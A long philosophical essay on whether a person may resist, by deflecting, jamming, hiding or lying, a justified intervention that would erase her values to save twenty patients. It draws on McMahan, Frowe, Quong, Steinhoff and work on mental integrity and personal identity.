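McMahan compares the explosion to a case in which five people trapped on a trolley track can save themselves only by detonating a bomb that derails the trolley and kills five bystanders. If his earlier arguments are correct, they may not detonate it. He compares deflecting the debris to a case in which the five can save themselves by switching the trolley onto a branch line where five others are trapped. A stranger may not pull the switch, since swapping one group for the other gains nothing, but it seems more plausible that the five themselves may. McMahan suggests that turning a threat away from yourself and towards someone else may fall morally between declining to save a person and killing them in other ways.

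He then considers Two-Option Bombing, in which the airmen can destroy the target so that the debris either lands on the village or hits their own plane, and they have no parachutes. Some people would say that the airmen must accept the debris themselves, and that the same duty entitles the villagers to send it back. To test this, McMahan imagines a trolley heading for five people. A man with a switch is trapped on the left-hand branch, and a woman on the right. He can do nothing, turn the trolley towards himself or turn it towards her.

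The man would be allowed to turn the trolley towards the woman if hers were the only branch, and he would be allowed not to turn it towards himself if his were the only branch. McMahan points out that this doesn't show that the man may turn it towards her when both branches are open, because the extra option might make that choice unfair. McMahan still thinks the man may do this, though Thomson disagrees. But McMahan also thinks the woman may send the trolley back towards the man if she can. She doesn't need to show that he did anything wrong. This supports letting the villagers deflect the debris, and by extension it supports Nora's mirror.

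The airmen's profession might give the villagers another reason. A US Army and Marine Corps manual says that soldiers must often accept some risk to spare civilians. If the airmen have a duty to take the debris on themselves but choose to send it towards the village, their choice is unjustified and the villagers may even use the plane as a shield. It is less clear what follows when the airmen have no such choice. One could say that the villagers merely enforce the duty the airmen would have had if they could choose. But the same manual says that soldiers need not forfeit their lives. Also, not every duty is enforceable. McMahan imagines that he ought to give a large sum to a charity but is away climbing mountains, and the charity still may not take the money from his bank account.

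According to the encyclopedia, Quong thinks that Workman may kill Engineer, at least when this doesn't prevent the five from being saved, while Frowe thinks he may not kill her even after they are safe. Frowe argues that Engineer isn't liable and that killing her isn't the lesser evil. That argument succeeds only if there is no third kind of justification, and Quong asserts that there is one. The mirror is therefore Nora's strongest case for harming a technician who keeps his rights, because she uses nothing of his, the patients recover, and he suffers the same harm he was about to inflict on her. The case for shooting him is much weaker, even setting aside whether a gun is disproportionate.

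### Relatives and friends

Suppose Nora's father is standing next to the mirror. McMahan's 2005 account requires him to stay neutral. By 2014, McMahan was tempted to extend the permission to parents and spouses, but saw two difficulties. First, it is hard to say which relationships are close enough. Second, Nora's permission to favour herself comes from being Nora, whereas her father's permission to favour her would come from being her parent. If he may help her, then, he has a separate permission rather than a share in hers.

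One of these permissions could exist without the other. McMahan allows that a person might have no agent-relative permission to defend themselves against a justified threatener, but still have what he calls an associative permission to defend their child. Nora would then have to leave the mirror alone, while her father could pick it up. Steinhoff's account of Man on the Track also suggests this, though it sounds absurd at first, because the account traces the parent's permission to a duty that nobody has towards themselves. Seth Lazar instead holds that such duties add weight to what happens to the people we are close to, and so affect what counts as the lesser evil when we defend them.

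A close friend could have such a permission too, though presumably a weaker one. The case is less clear for a member of Nora's congregation who barely knows her but dreads losing another believer. That person has a stake in the survival of the faith but no special tie to Nora, and if the permission rests on relationships, sharing her commitments isn't enough. The technician has relatives too, so if Nora's father may raise the mirror, the technician's sister may presumably try to knock it out of his hand.

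### What Nora must have at stake

Philosophers who defend an agent-relative permission mostly discuss people who are about to die. That permission covers Nora only if her interest in keeping her commitments resembles, in several ways, an interest in staying alive. The commitments must be hers in a sense that gives her a right to them, or at least must "belong to" her, as Quong's principle requires. She must also have no duty to give them up for the patients, as the Signal case assumes.

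Her interest must also be personal. For an agent-relative permission, it must matter specially to Nora that *she* goes on caring about her cause or her faith. Losing these commitments must be a loss to her, even though she won't feel it as one once the signal has changed her values. Nora may also think that her cause matters because it helps thousands of people, or that her faith matters because it is true. But those would be reasons for anyone, including the porter, to protect her commitments, and they would have to be weighed directly against twenty lives.

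Finally, her loss must be serious enough to make the particular harm she does to the technician proportionate. If she uses the mirror, she can point out that he would lose the same kind of thing she is trying to keep. If she uses the gun, she would have to show that her commitments can be weighed against his life.

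## May a person resist by lying, hiding or blocking, if nobody is attacked?

If Nora jams the transmitter, the technician keeps his life and his commitments. Since she doesn't harm him, it matters much less whether he is liable to harm. The objection to jamming it is that twenty people will die whom he would otherwise have saved.

### The man with two switches

McMahan thinks the villagers may jam the plane's bomb doors but probably may not shoot it down. He assumes they have no duty to sacrifice their own lives to save the 100 civilians. If so, they also seem to have no duty to let someone else sacrifice them, as long as they can prevent it without causing any further harm.

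McMahan supports this step with a trolley case. A bystander can turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a side track, where it will kill one trapped man. The trapped man has two switches. One turns the trolley towards him, and the other disables the bystander's switch. Nearly everyone accepts that the man may leave the first switch alone and let the five die. If so, McMahan argues, it seems the man may also disable the bystander's switch before the bystander can use it.

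One could object that the man merely lets the five die when he leaves a switch alone, but takes a step to ensure their deaths when he disables the bystander's. The philosopher Alec Walen offers a reason to permit both. In the 3:16 AM interview *On Permissible Killing*, he describes a "right of non-sacrifice", based on the principle that we have our own lives to lead. This right normally concerns what people may refuse to do, but Walen thinks it also has a positive side. If that side covers disabling a switch, the reason Nora may leave the button alone is also a reason she may jam the transmitter.

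A further question is whether anyone may stop Nora from jamming it. Steinhoff thinks the villagers keep a claim-right to defend themselves, so the airmen would infringe that right by interfering, even if the raid were important enough to justify it. On that view, the technician would infringe a second right of Nora's by unplugging her jammer. Steinhoff also mentions a weaker position that someone might adopt on McMahan's behalf, that the right to life gives people a claim-right to defend themselves by milder means but not by lethal ones. This would explain why the villagers may jam the doors but not shoot. It fits less well with McMahan's suggestion that a stranger might be permitted to stop them, which makes their permission to jam the doors look more like a liberty than a claim-right.

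### Killing people and preventing their rescue

Five people die when the trapped man saves himself, while 20 die for every villager saved by the villagers' jammer. If killing five people to save 100 is proportionate, it may seem to follow that saving the five is disproportionate when the 100 die as a result.

McMahan replies that proportionality depends on how the defender brings about the deaths as well as on how many there are. Suppose a murderer is about to kill you, and you can stop him only with a grenade that will also kill two bystanders. You may not use it. Now suppose no bystanders are at risk, but the murderer is a surgeon who is due to perform two operations tomorrow that nobody else can perform. If you kill him, both patients will die. McMahan thinks you may still kill him, even though two innocent people die in each case.

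He explains this by arguing that a death counts less against a defender who prevents a rescue than against one who kills. He cites Matthew Hanser, who argues that preventing people from being saved is a separate category, morally closer to letting them die than to killing them. If that is right, the bombers' raid, which kills five people, and the villagers' jamming, which leaves 100 to die, can both be proportionate.

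The surgeon example supports the claim that these deaths count for less, but it doesn't show that they count for little enough in Nora's case. The surgeon is a murderer, and one could blame him for depriving his patients of their operations, but the technician has done nothing comparable. The operations also have nothing to do with the murder, so you have no wish to stop them, while Nora has to stop the act that would save the patients. She would be delighted if someone else saved them, but anyone who thinks intentions matter may still see a difference between aiming to stop a rescue and stopping one as a side effect.

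McMahan accepts that the number of lives at stake also matters. If it were high enough, the villagers would have to let the bombers kill them, and they might even have to give their own lives to save the civilians. He leaves open whether the second duty requires more lives at stake than the first, and he simply assumes that 100 is too few to make jamming the doors wrong.

That open question affects whether Nora may jam the transmitter. The Signal case assumes that twenty lives are too few to give her a duty to press the button herself. If the duty to let someone else press it begins at the same number, she may jam the transmitter. But if that duty begins at a lower number, she might have to let the technician press the button even though she may refuse to press it herself. McMahan's case of the trapped man suggests that the two numbers are close, since most people see little difference between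 its two switches, but it doesn't show that they are the same.

This permission wouldn't extend to Victor if he is liable to lose his commitments, because McMahan thinks people who are liable to a harm usually may not prevent it, even by harmless means.

### Hiding and playing for time

Nora might be able to hide instead of jamming anything. Suppose the hospital has a lead-lined room, and the patients will recover whether or not she is inside it. If she can reach it in time, she may go in. But then, as with the metal cap, changing her was never necessary, so she would not be resisting a justified interference.

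The case is harder if someone will die because she escapes. Suppose she needs thirty seconds to reach the room, and one of the twenty patients will die if the technician waits. He can save all twenty and erase her commitments, or save nineteen and leave her as she is. Because he can save nineteen without changing her, only the twentieth patient's life could justify sending the signal immediately, and one life may not be enough.

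The same comparison applies to what Nora does. Holding the door to the transmitter room shut for thirty seconds before letting the technician in prevents the rescue of one person, while jamming the transmitter prevents the rescue of twenty. Someone who thinks she must not resist when twenty lives are at stake could still allow her to hold the door. If holding the door is enough to protect her, it is hard to see how she could justify jamming the transmitter.

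### Must the technician send the signal?

Helen Frowe would forbid the jammer in the original case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks that Workman may not prevent the rescue of the five even if he can do so without harming anyone. Her argument has two premises:

1. People usually have a duty to act on a lesser-evil justification for defending others.
2. If morality requires someone to do something, it cannot also permit someone else to prevent it.

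Engineer therefore has a duty to divert the trolley, and Workman may not stop her. If the same reasoning applies to values, the technician must send the signal and Nora must let him.

In *Lesser-Evil Justifications for Harming*, Frowe (2018) defends the first premise by treating such cases as rescues. Ordinarily, we have a duty to rescue people unless doing so would require too great a sacrifice from us or violate somebody's rights. When neither exception applies, she argues, we must carry out the rescue even if it harms innocent people. The technician loses nothing by pressing the button, and he only infringes Nora's right against the signal rather than violating it. On this reasoning, he has a duty to press it, just as a passer-by has a duty to pull a child out of a pond if he can.

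Most philosophers who have considered the question disagree with Frowe. They think Engineer may save the five but doesn't have to, because she can't be morally required to kill Workman. The encyclopedia presents Frowe's argument as a challenge to explain why the duty to rescue stops applying in these cases. Derek Parfit's Consent Principle may also support her. Under this principle, roughly, it is wrong to treat people in ways they couldn't rationally consent to. McMahan points out that the five villagers could rationally consent to die as a side effect of saving 100 people, but the 100 couldn't rationally consent to be left to die for the sake of five. The principle therefore seems to require the bombing, though McMahan doesn't commit himself to it.

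Gordon-Solmon and Pummer (2022), in *Lesser-Evil Justifications*, argue against Frowe's principle about rescue, that we must always prevent harm when we can do so without violating rights or making an unreasonable sacrifice. They note that Frowe accepts that the reasons for saving people and against infringing a right could be exactly equal. An agent could then permissibly do either, so the principle can't be true. They suggest replacing it with the claim that we must prevent harm when the moral reasons to do so *outweigh* the reasons against it.

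This concession is small so far, because exact ties are rare and easily broken. If five lives exactly balanced Workman's right, Engineer would have to act if he could also save one more person's leg. But Gordon-Solmon and Pummer argue that the reasons in these cases are usually only roughly balanced. Slightly higher pay settles a choice between two otherwise identical law firms, but if you are torn between law and philosophy, slightly higher pay in law probably won't settle it, because the careers differ in too many ways. Similarly, they think, the reasons to save five people may roughly balance the reason not to kill Workman, and so may the reasons to save six.

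They suggest, for example, that Engineer may not turn the trolley to save one person, may choose whether to turn it to save between three and eighteen, and must turn it to save 100. They also propose that if saving *N* people is enough to make it permissible to infringe a right, then saving more than *M* times *N* makes it a duty, where *M* is greater than one. If *M* is five and three lives can override a right, the agent may choose whether to infringe it to save between three and fifteen people. The right not to be killed as a means is stronger. If overriding it takes 100 lives, the agent may choose when between 100 and 500 lives are at stake.

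On these numbers, which are only illustrative, the reply may help Workman more than Nora. With *M* at five, the technician is free not to save twenty people only if it takes at least four lives to override Nora's right. But if three lives are enough to override Workman's right to life, it would be surprising if Nora's right against losing her commitments took more to override. So even if Frowe is wrong about the trolley, the technician may have a duty to send the signal. In the blood donation case, he changes Nora's values as a means to saving the patients. If her right against that is correspondingly stronger, he has more freedom to refuse.

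Other critics attack the duty to rescue more directly. Graham (2023), in *Must we turn the trolley?*, argues that we need not always prevent harm when we can do so without violating rights or bearing an unreasonable burden. He also gives a separate argument, originally from Frances Kamm, that it is permissible not to turn the trolley. Gordon-Solmon (2023), in *How (and How Not) to Defend Lesser-Evil Options*, also criticises Frowe's argument, and her joint article with Pummer cites her for a way to reject even the amended principle. The joint article mentions another possibility, based on Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that require an act and reasons that merely justify it. Twenty lives might be a strong enough reason to make the signal permissible without making it a duty.

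If any of these critics is right about Nora's case, the technician may send the signal but doesn't have to. Frowe's argument then doesn't show that Nora has a duty to let him. That doesn't mean she may jam the transmitter, since she could still owe the patients a duty not to for some other reason.

### May someone stop a rescue that morality requires?

Suppose the technician does have a duty to send the signal. Nora must let him send it only if morality never permits one person to prevent another from doing their duty. Hurd's correspondence thesis would imply this principle, but the thesis is at least as controversial. Frowe's premise is more modest because it applies only to required acts, not to all justified ones.

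The premise is false as a claim about all duties. Suppose the woman at the auction has promised the children's hospital that she will buy the painting if she can afford it. She now has a duty to buy it, but the collector may still outbid her. Frowe could restrict the premise to duties to rescue people from serious harm, but that version also seems false. Suppose a woman on a pier has a duty to throw the only lifebuoy to two drowning swimmers, and a third drowning swimmer can grab it before she gets there. It is hard to believe that he must leave it for the other two.

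Frowe might reply that the third swimmer uses something he has as good a claim to as anyone, whereas Nora's jammer only stops a rescue. That difference is real, but Nora, unlike the swimmer, is defending herself against someone who is about to infringe her rights.

The exception for rescues that require a great sacrifice suggests a deeper reason to doubt the premise. The technician has a duty to send the signal partly because he sacrifices nothing by sending it. But Nora would lose the commitments around which she has built her life if she let him. If a great sacrifice can excuse people from carrying out a rescue, perhaps it can also excuse them from submitting to one. Nora would then have no duty to let the technician send the signal, even though he has a duty to send it.

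Frowe can answer that preventing a rescue is worse than declining to carry one out, so a loss that excuses declining may not excuse preventing. In *Help!* (2026), she bases the limits of the duty to rescue on how far we must use ourselves as a means for the benefit of others. She rejects the natural explanation of the exception, that a prerogative to favour our own interests sets those limits. She also connects our right not to save people with the wrongness of others forcing us to save them. This could help Nora in the blood donation case, where the technician turns her into a rescuer. It probably helps her less in the Signal case, where her loss contributes nothing to the rescue.

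War provides some evidence against Frowe's premise, though it is hard to interpret. The Soviet Union wanted some Finnish territory to help it defend Leningrad against the Nazis, and offered Finland a larger area in exchange. Finland refused, and the Soviet Union invaded. More than a million civilians later died in the siege of Leningrad. McMahan asks us to suppose that the Finns were entitled to refuse and that the Soviets had a compelling lesser-evil justification for taking the land anyway. Almost everyone outside the Soviet Union thought the Finns were right to fight. If the Soviets also had a duty to invade, Frowe's premise implies that the Finns had to let them. But many of Finland's admirers may not have believed that the Soviets had any justification, so their admiration is little evidence that people may resist a justified invader.

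The premise is therefore doubtful even if people have a duty to act on their lesser-evil justifications. Frowe's case then rests only on the thought that twenty deaths are too many for Nora to bring about by stopping a rescue. McMahan agrees that some number of deaths would be too many, but disagrees with Frowe about how high that number is.

### Lying to someone who has done nothing wrong

Nora could also get the technician to leave by lying to him that the transmitter is faulty and will kill the patients. The encyclopedia's discussion of justified threateners covers grenades and jammed switches but not lies, so the arguments below apply work on lying to a new kind of case.

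The usual example is a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding. In the 1790s the French writer Benjamin Constant argued that we owe the truth only to people who have a right to it, and that nobody has a right to a truth that harms others. Immanuel Kant replied that you must not lie even to the murderer. Constant's rule gives no clear answer about Nora, because telling the truth about the transmitter harms her and saves twenty other people.

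In Sidgwick's version, attackers may lose their right to the truth as they lose their right to personal security, so the answer depends on liability. If Steinhoff is right that a justified attacker is liable to be killed, it would be odd if Nora were allowed to shoot the technician but not to deceive him. If McMahan is right that the technician keeps his right not to be harmed, there is no obvious reason to think he has lost his claim to the truth, since he has asked an honest question for a good purpose.

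Christine Korsgaard, in *The Right to Lie* (1986), argues that Kant's own theory leaves some room for lying to the murderer. One of Kant's tests is whether an action would still achieve its purpose if everyone in the same situation did it. Most lies fail this test because nobody would believe them. But the murderer probably hides his plan and assumes you don't know who he is. Even if everybody lied to murderers, he would believe you because he wouldn't realise you had recognised him. The technician hides nothing, and he knows what Nora stands to lose. If everyone in her position invented a fault, technicians would stop believing them. Korsgaard also thinks Kant's principle of treating people as ends is stricter about lying than this test, but that we may depart from it when dealing with evil. The technician isn't evil, so this exception doesn't help Nora either.

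In *Speech Matters* (2014), Seana Shiffrin argues that lying is distinctively wrong because it damages our best way of finding out what other people think, not because it causes false beliefs. She still allows a false answer to the murderer, because he isn't entitled to rely on your sincerity about something he needs to know in order to kill. The technician does seem entitled to rely on Nora's sincerity. Her lie is also especially damaging because it is a false warning. If people often invented faults to protect themselves, a technician might ignore a true warning and kill his patients.

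Some ways of keeping the truth from him don't have this drawback. Suppose the transmitter needs an access code that Nora knows, and the technician asks her for it.

- If she says nothing, she declines to help with the rescue. The Signal case assumes that she has no duty to save the patients at the cost of her commitments, and that seems to cover telling him the code as well as pressing the button.
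- If she takes the only written copy from his desk and hides it, she removes something he would otherwise have used. Morally, this is close to jamming the transmitter.
- If she says that she doesn't know the code, she lies, but only about herself. He learns nothing false about the transmitter or the patients, and can go on looking for the code elsewhere.
- If she says that using the code will kill the patients, she uses his concern for them to make him abandon them.

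The last option seems the worst because Nora gets the technician to take part in a disaster he is trying to prevent. The false warning gives him a reason to stop looking for another way to save the patients, whereas a jammer leaves him aware of what has happened and free to keep looking. The outcome doesn't explain the difference, since the patients die in every case if he has no other way to get the code. Nor does Nora "use" the technician in Quinn's sense, because she would be better off if he had never been there.

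Even so, a lie does much less to the technician's mind than the signal would do to Nora's. It gives him one false belief, which he can correct when he discovers the truth. By Douglas's criteria, which include how central the affected mental states are and how long the change lasts, the signal is by far the more serious interference. Nora can fairly say that if he may erase her deepest commitments, she doesn't have to give them up merely because he has a claim not to be lied to. The patients' claim to be rescued is a much stronger objection to her lying.

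McMahan doesn't apply his view to lying, but one of his remarks may allow it. He says that an owner of insulin who has no duty to give it up may stop a justified taker as long as he doesn't seriously harm her. Telling her that he has none left would stop her without serious harm. If that lie is permissible, Nora probably may say that she doesn't know the code, at least if she may also jam the transmitter. The false warning needs more justification than jamming, because it wrongs the technician in a way that jamming doesn't.

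A lie about Nora's own values might be easier to defend. Suppose that in the blood donation case the technician has to know which of her beliefs stands in the way before he can erase it, and she names the wrong one. People don't ordinarily owe strangers an account of their deepest convictions, and she would be protecting the very thing that he is asking about. But she could protect it equally well by saying nothing, unless her silence would give her away. If silence is enough, she has no need to lie. (Whether she may stay silent before a court depends on what a court can require of her.)

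### Who permits what

The table shows what four philosophers permit when the interferer has a lesser-evil justification and the resister isn't liable to the harm. Their verdicts concern cases where lives are at stake, so applying them to Nora requires further argument. "Open" marks a question that the author's stated verdict doesn't settle. Quong's verdict on Workman covers only killing that doesn't prevent the rescue. Steinhoff quotes Quong's remark that a bomber and a civilian may each infringe the other's rights "if necessary". This suggests a wider permission but leaves open how many deaths it would allow.

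| Author | Blocking the rescue without harming anyone | Harming the interferer in a way that prevents the rescue | Harming the interferer without preventing the rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhoff | Open, though his view of killing implies that it is permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Quong | Open | Open | Permitted |
| McMahan | Permitted, unless too many lives are at stake | Probably not permitted | Depends on the method: not by using the interferer, perhaps by deflecting the threat |
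| Frowe | Not permitted | Not permitted | Not permitted |

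## Does it matter that values are at stake and not a life?

The bombers would kill the villagers, whereas the technician would change Nora's values and leave her alive. She would lose something she very much wanted to keep, but she would still have a future and may come to like it. She may even be losing values she ought to have given up years ago. The villagers had no duty to give up their lives, and they will never be glad that the bomb fell.

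### Between an injury and a death

Medical ethicists grade harms by magnitude, severity, duration and reversibility, and Cassinadri applies the same scale to the mind. He divides mental harms into those that hurt, such as distress, and those that disable, such as the loss of a mental capacity. Nora's loss fits neither description well, because the signal is painless and afterwards she can reason, plan and choose as well as before. Cassinadri recognises that changing someone's values is a special kind of harm, but he treats it as a subset of the harms that hurt or disable. On that classification, a painless change that left every ability intact might be a lesser harm than a sprained ankle.

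Thomas Douglas's "Protecting Minds" (2026) offers a more useful measure by asking what makes a mental state important. A state can be important because many others depend on it. Much of Douglas's own thinking, for example, depends on his belief in the scientific method. A state can also be important because the person identifies with it, as someone might with an attachment to a friend who died long ago, even if it has little influence on anything else. Nora's faith is probably important in both ways. It affects whom she trusts, how she spends her money and what she expects after death, and it is the first thing she would mention if someone asked who she was.

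Another possible measure is alienation, the sense that one's own mental states are foreign. Cassinadri reports that, for Zohny and colleagues, a right to mental integrity protects people only from this harm. Nora may well feel it if she loses only her faith. She might sit in her old pew, know every hymn and feel nothing. But if the signal replaced nearly everything she cared about, few old commitments would remain to clash with the new ones, and she might not feel alienated at all. Since a more thorough change can produce less alienation, alienation is a poor measure of how much she has lost. *The Negative Dimension* (Ligthart, Dore-Horgan and Meynen, 2025) quotes a UN Special Rapporteur on torture who makes a similar point about suffering. The rapporteur says that suppressing the pain with drugs or hypnosis doesn't by itself exclude a profound disruption of someone's mental identity from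 the definition of torture.

The most extreme changes of values might amount to death. Derek Parfit held that a person continues to exist as long as an overlapping chain of strong psychological connections, such as memories, intentions, beliefs, desires and character traits, links each day to the next. The connections are strong enough if at least half as many hold over any day as hold over a day in nearly every actual person's life. On this view, a signal that destroyed more than half of Nora's connections at once would end her existence, even though her body survived. The arguments about killing would then apply with little change.

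Even a signal that replaced nearly all Nora's commitments would probably not do this, because she would still have her memories, her skills and her quick temper. Ligthart and colleagues likewise think that brain stimulation to reduce aggression is very unlikely to reach Parfit's threshold. The threshold also gives odd results. It compares one day with the next, so Nora would survive if a technician replaced her commitments gradually over twenty years, but might not if he replaced them in an afternoon. Destroying 49 per cent of her connections would injure her, while destroying 51 per cent would end her existence. It is hard to believe that what she may do to stop him depends on that difference.

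Marya Schechtman, whose account of identity Ligthart and colleagues also discuss, thinks that people make themselves who they are through the stories they tell about their lives, and that a trait is less fully theirs if they can't explain how it fits. If a friend asked Nora why she no longer prayed, she could only answer that a transmitter had stopped her. Schechtman adds that even radical change can become part of a coherent story with time and support. A patient who chose brain stimulation can say that they wanted to be rid of their depression. Nora didn't choose her change, so her story would be harder to tell, though she might eventually tell it as one about how twenty people survived.

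Losing her faith therefore seems worse for Nora than most injuries, because so much else in her life depends on it. It seems less bad than death, because she keeps her memories, her abilities and many years in which to find other things to care about. Martyrs typically died because they refused to renounce their faith, which they thought would be wrong. Nora renounces nothing if a machine erases hers, so the example of martyrs doesn't prove that keeping a faith can matter more than staying alive.

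The smaller Nora's loss, the fewer lives the signal must save to be justified, and the less she may do to the technician to prevent it. A smaller loss also makes it harder to assume that she would have no duty to press the button herself.

### Values a person ought to give up

Suppose instead that the signal erases a hatred of immigrants that Nora has held for thirty years but never acted on. She ought to give up this hatred whether or not anyone's life depends on it. But it didn't cause the patients' illness, so it doesn't make her liable in the way Victor's sabotage may make him liable.

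Many people think that even vicious thoughts deserve some protection. In *Why Is It Wrong to Punish Thought?*, Mendlow argues that a firm intention to commit a crime can be dangerous, culpable and provable, which are the usual marks of a punishable act. Yet most people recoil from punishing it. Mendlow asks whether such a punishment wrongs the thinker. He points out that John Stuart Mill's defence of free speech doesn't help, because Mill objects that silencing an opinion robs the human race, not that it wrongs the speaker. The legal philosopher R. A. Duff offers a more promising explanation. Duff thinks the state must treat someone who merely intends a crime as still able to change their mind, so it may reason with them but not punish them. Mendlow replies that Duff assumes the intention isn't already a punishable wrong.

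On Duff's argument, the hateful Nora would have an interest in a fair chance to reform herself, which the signal takes away by doing it for her. Losing that chance is a real loss, but she has already had thirty years to change, while the patients have only minutes left. Even if she were immune from punishment, it also wouldn't readily follow that she has a claim against losing her hatred, because punishment condemns people and makes them suffer, and the technician does neither.

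A stronger argument for protecting bad values is that the wrong lies in how someone changes them. *The Right to Mental Autonomy* (2024) describes the right at stake as a right to form attitudes in light of reasons. The signal would infringe that right no matter how bad the attitude it removed was.

One of Douglas's cases supports the same conclusion. In *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference* (2024), your housemate Lucien feels gloomy, and while he sleeps you lift his mood for a week by passing a small current through his brain. Douglas thinks you wrong him, even if a barista caused the gloom by spiking his coffee, and even if Lucien doesn't endorse feeling that way. If people have a right against losing a mood that someone else imposed on them, they may also have a right against losing a prejudice that their parents or a propagandist taught them.

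These arguments support the claim that the technician still infringes a right of Nora's, but not that she loses much. If he could aim the signal either at her or at another visitor, who would lose his love for his children, almost anyone in his place would aim it at Nora. Douglas's measure of importance doesn't explain why, because she may identify with her hatred as strongly as the father identifies with his love. How much a mind changes is a separate matter from how much its owner loses by the change. A right to mental integrity protects people against changes to their minds, but whether a defence is proportionate surely also depends on how much they would lose.

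Some theorists think that "moral bioenhancement", the use of drugs or other biological means to make people morally better, ought to be compulsory. *Compulsory moral bioenhancement should be covert* (2018) argues that if so, it is a matter of public health, and people should receive it without knowing. They could not then resist it. But the comparison with public health is imperfect. After compulsory vaccination, people can still judge the programme by the standards they had before, but they may no longer have those standards if the state has changed their values.

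A duty to reform doesn't automatically entitle others to enforce it, as McMahan's example of the charity and the mountain climber shows. But the technician is acting to save twenty lives, not to enforce Nora's duty to stop hating people. Her duty matters because it undermines her excuse for stopping him. If she ought to give up the hatred even when no lives are at stake, she can hardly refuse to give it up to save twenty people. So she may not jam the transmitter, though she may still wear the metal cap. Using the mirror seems little better than jamming, since the technician would lose worthwhile commitments so that she could keep a hatred she ought to give up.

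False values are different from cruel ones. If there is no God, Nora's faith is mistaken, but much in her life may still depend on it, such as old friendships, consolation when her mother died and the years she has spent visiting prisoners. She has an interest in keeping these things whether or not her beliefs are true. Perhaps she ought to examine her faith more critically than she does, but that wouldn't oblige her to be without it, and she can't examine it if the signal removes it.

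### "You'll be glad I did it"

A year later, Nora meets the technician in the street and thanks him. She has taken up sailing, sleeps late on Sundays and doesn't miss her faith at all. It seems odd to insist that she still has a complaint.

L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), raised a similar puzzle about people's own choices. Becoming a parent may change what you care about in ways you can't foresee, so it is unclear whether to decide by your present preferences or your later ones. Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes that people give some weight to their past, present and future values. If Nora were choosing for herself, this might favour the signal, provided her later values rated her later life highly enough. But the proposal is about choices people make for themselves. If the technician could use it to choose for Nora, he would do best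 to install whatever values were easiest to satisfy.

Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald, in *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, discuss a right that Farbod Akhlaghi proposed to explain when we may try to stop someone from making a transformative choice. Nora's situation is the reverse, because the technician is choosing a transformation for her rather than stopping her from choosing one. If people have a right to decide for themselves whether to become someone very different, he presumably infringes that right too.

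Her later gladness is also weak evidence that the signal was good for her. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, considers how much future desires should matter in deciding what to do. In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (2015), she discusses the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses to the value of parenthood. They are reasonably glad that their children exist, but they may mistake this gladness for evidence about whether having children was a good choice. Likewise, Nora might meet her husband on a sailing course she would never have taken as a believer. She would have every reason to be glad about him, but her gladness would be very little evidence about whether the signal was good for her.

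*Transforming Others* (Howard 2015) examines the version of this reasoning that the technician would need. When we make a decision that will change who somebody becomes, we may want to justify it by predicting that they will be glad. Howard finds this tempting but thinks it has limits. One limit in Nora's case is that the signal produces the approval that is supposed to justify it. If the technician could make the signal induce gratitude as well, his justification would be no better. Nora will also probably be glad whichever way things go, so predicting that she will be glad can't favour either outcome. If she keeps her faith, she may thank God for her jammer, however sorry she is about the patients.

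Approval counts for more when it comes from something the person already cared about. Ligthart and colleagues imagine a prisoner who has tried for years to control his aggressive outbursts. Electrical stimulation of his brain frightens him, but he feels forced to accept it because it improves his chances of parole. It works, and he is very happy with the result. They suggest that the change need not damage his identity, since it fits an aim he already had. Nora has no such wish to lose her faith. She does care about human life, and she may say afterwards that she is glad the patients survived. But she could have said the same before the signal, and she can be glad they survived and still think the technician wronged her.

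Nora's later approval therefore doesn't mean she consented to the infringement. It is more like forgiveness. She can waive any compensation she is owed, but only the person who is owed it can do so. If the signal changed her so much that she became a different person by Parfit's standard, the woman who thanks the technician has no more authority to waive the compensation than a stranger has.

The same uncertainty affects who should receive the compensation. By McMahan's reasoning, the twenty patients should pay it. If Nora has lost only her faith, they should pay her. They can at least make up for losses she still recognises, such as friends who no longer call. If they gave the money to her old church instead, she could object that they were spending her compensation on something she doesn't believe in. But if the earlier Nora no longer exists, the church seems the better recipient, for the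 same reason that people carry out the wishes of the dead.

Perhaps the best compensation would be to give Nora her faith back, if a second signal could restore it. But the changed Nora might refuse, and restoring her faith against her will would be another value modification without consent. She could try to avoid this problem by consenting before the first change. Douglas describes a patient who agrees, while fully competent, that a doctor may inject him with a calming drug if he becomes delirious. The changed Nora, however, would be a competent adult who no longer wants to believe, so her earlier instructions don't clearly bind her. A change of values can therefore be permanent even when it is technically reversible, because the changed person would have to agree to reverse it and may not want to.

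### Three settings of the signal

Suppose the transmitter has three settings. The lowest leaves Nora listless for a week, and then she recovers. The middle one permanently removes her faith and leaves everything else intact. The highest replaces nearly all her commitments, including her faith, cause, friendships and love for her father, although she remembers having had them. At each setting, the mirror would turn the same effect back on the technician.

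The table extends four philosophers' views from lives to values. All four would presumably let Nora refuse, argue or put on the metal cap, so the table covers only the mirror, the jammer and the gun. The lie about the access code is probably permissible if and only if the jammer is.

| View | Listless for a week | Loss of faith | Nearly all commitments replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhoff | Probably none of the three | Mirror, jammer and perhaps gun, if the loss is comparable to maiming | Mirror, jammer and probably gun |
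| Quong | Mirror doubtful; jammer and gun very doubtful | Mirror; jammer and gun open | Mirror; jammer and gun open |
| McMahan | Perhaps the mirror | Perhaps the mirror; jammer if twenty lives are not too many | Perhaps the mirror; probably the jammer |
| Frowe | None of the three | None of the three | None of the three |

Nora's right doesn't disappear on the lowest setting. If you wrong Lucien by cheering him up for a week, the technician presumably wrongs Nora by making her listless for a week. But most people would accept that you must put up with a bad week to save twenty lives. If Nora would have to press the button herself, knowing it would make her listless for a week, she may not jam the transmitter to avoid that week. For Steinhoff, the loss is also too small to meet the threshold for liability.

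A temporary mood can, however, have permanent effects. Douglas imagines that someone slips a mood-boosting drug into your coffee. Over the following days you develop a passion for model trains, partly because you feel less gloomy. He is unsure whether the passion makes the wrong worse. In Nora's case, a listless week might be long enough for her to resign from the cause she has served for thirty years. If such lasting effects count, the lowest setting is more serious than it looks. But she could ask a friend not to post any letters for her until the week is over, a much milder precaution than jamming the transmitter.

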